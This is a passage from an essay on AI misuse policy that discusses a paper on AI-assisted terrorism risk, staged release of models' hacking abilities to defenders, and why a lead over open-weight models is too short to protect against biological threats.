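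Others take the danger more seriously than Alexander does. *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, a Belfer Center paper that Stephen Casper and colleagues published in October, notes that government AI institutes and leading developers now treat a major AI-assisted terrorist attack as a credible concern.

Brockman describes a compromise that needs no ban. Earlier in 2026, OpenAI began releasing its models' hacking abilities only to trusted defenders, so they could find and fix flaws before open-weight models caught up. UK AISI also describes the gap between closed and open models as time to prepare. A gap of four to seven months may be enough for a well-run company to fix its most serious flaws, though probably not for a hospital with old equipment. It is far too short to develop a vaccine and give it to most of the world. For biology, a head start is therefore a poor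 substitute for testing a model before its release or keeping dangerous knowledge out of its weights.
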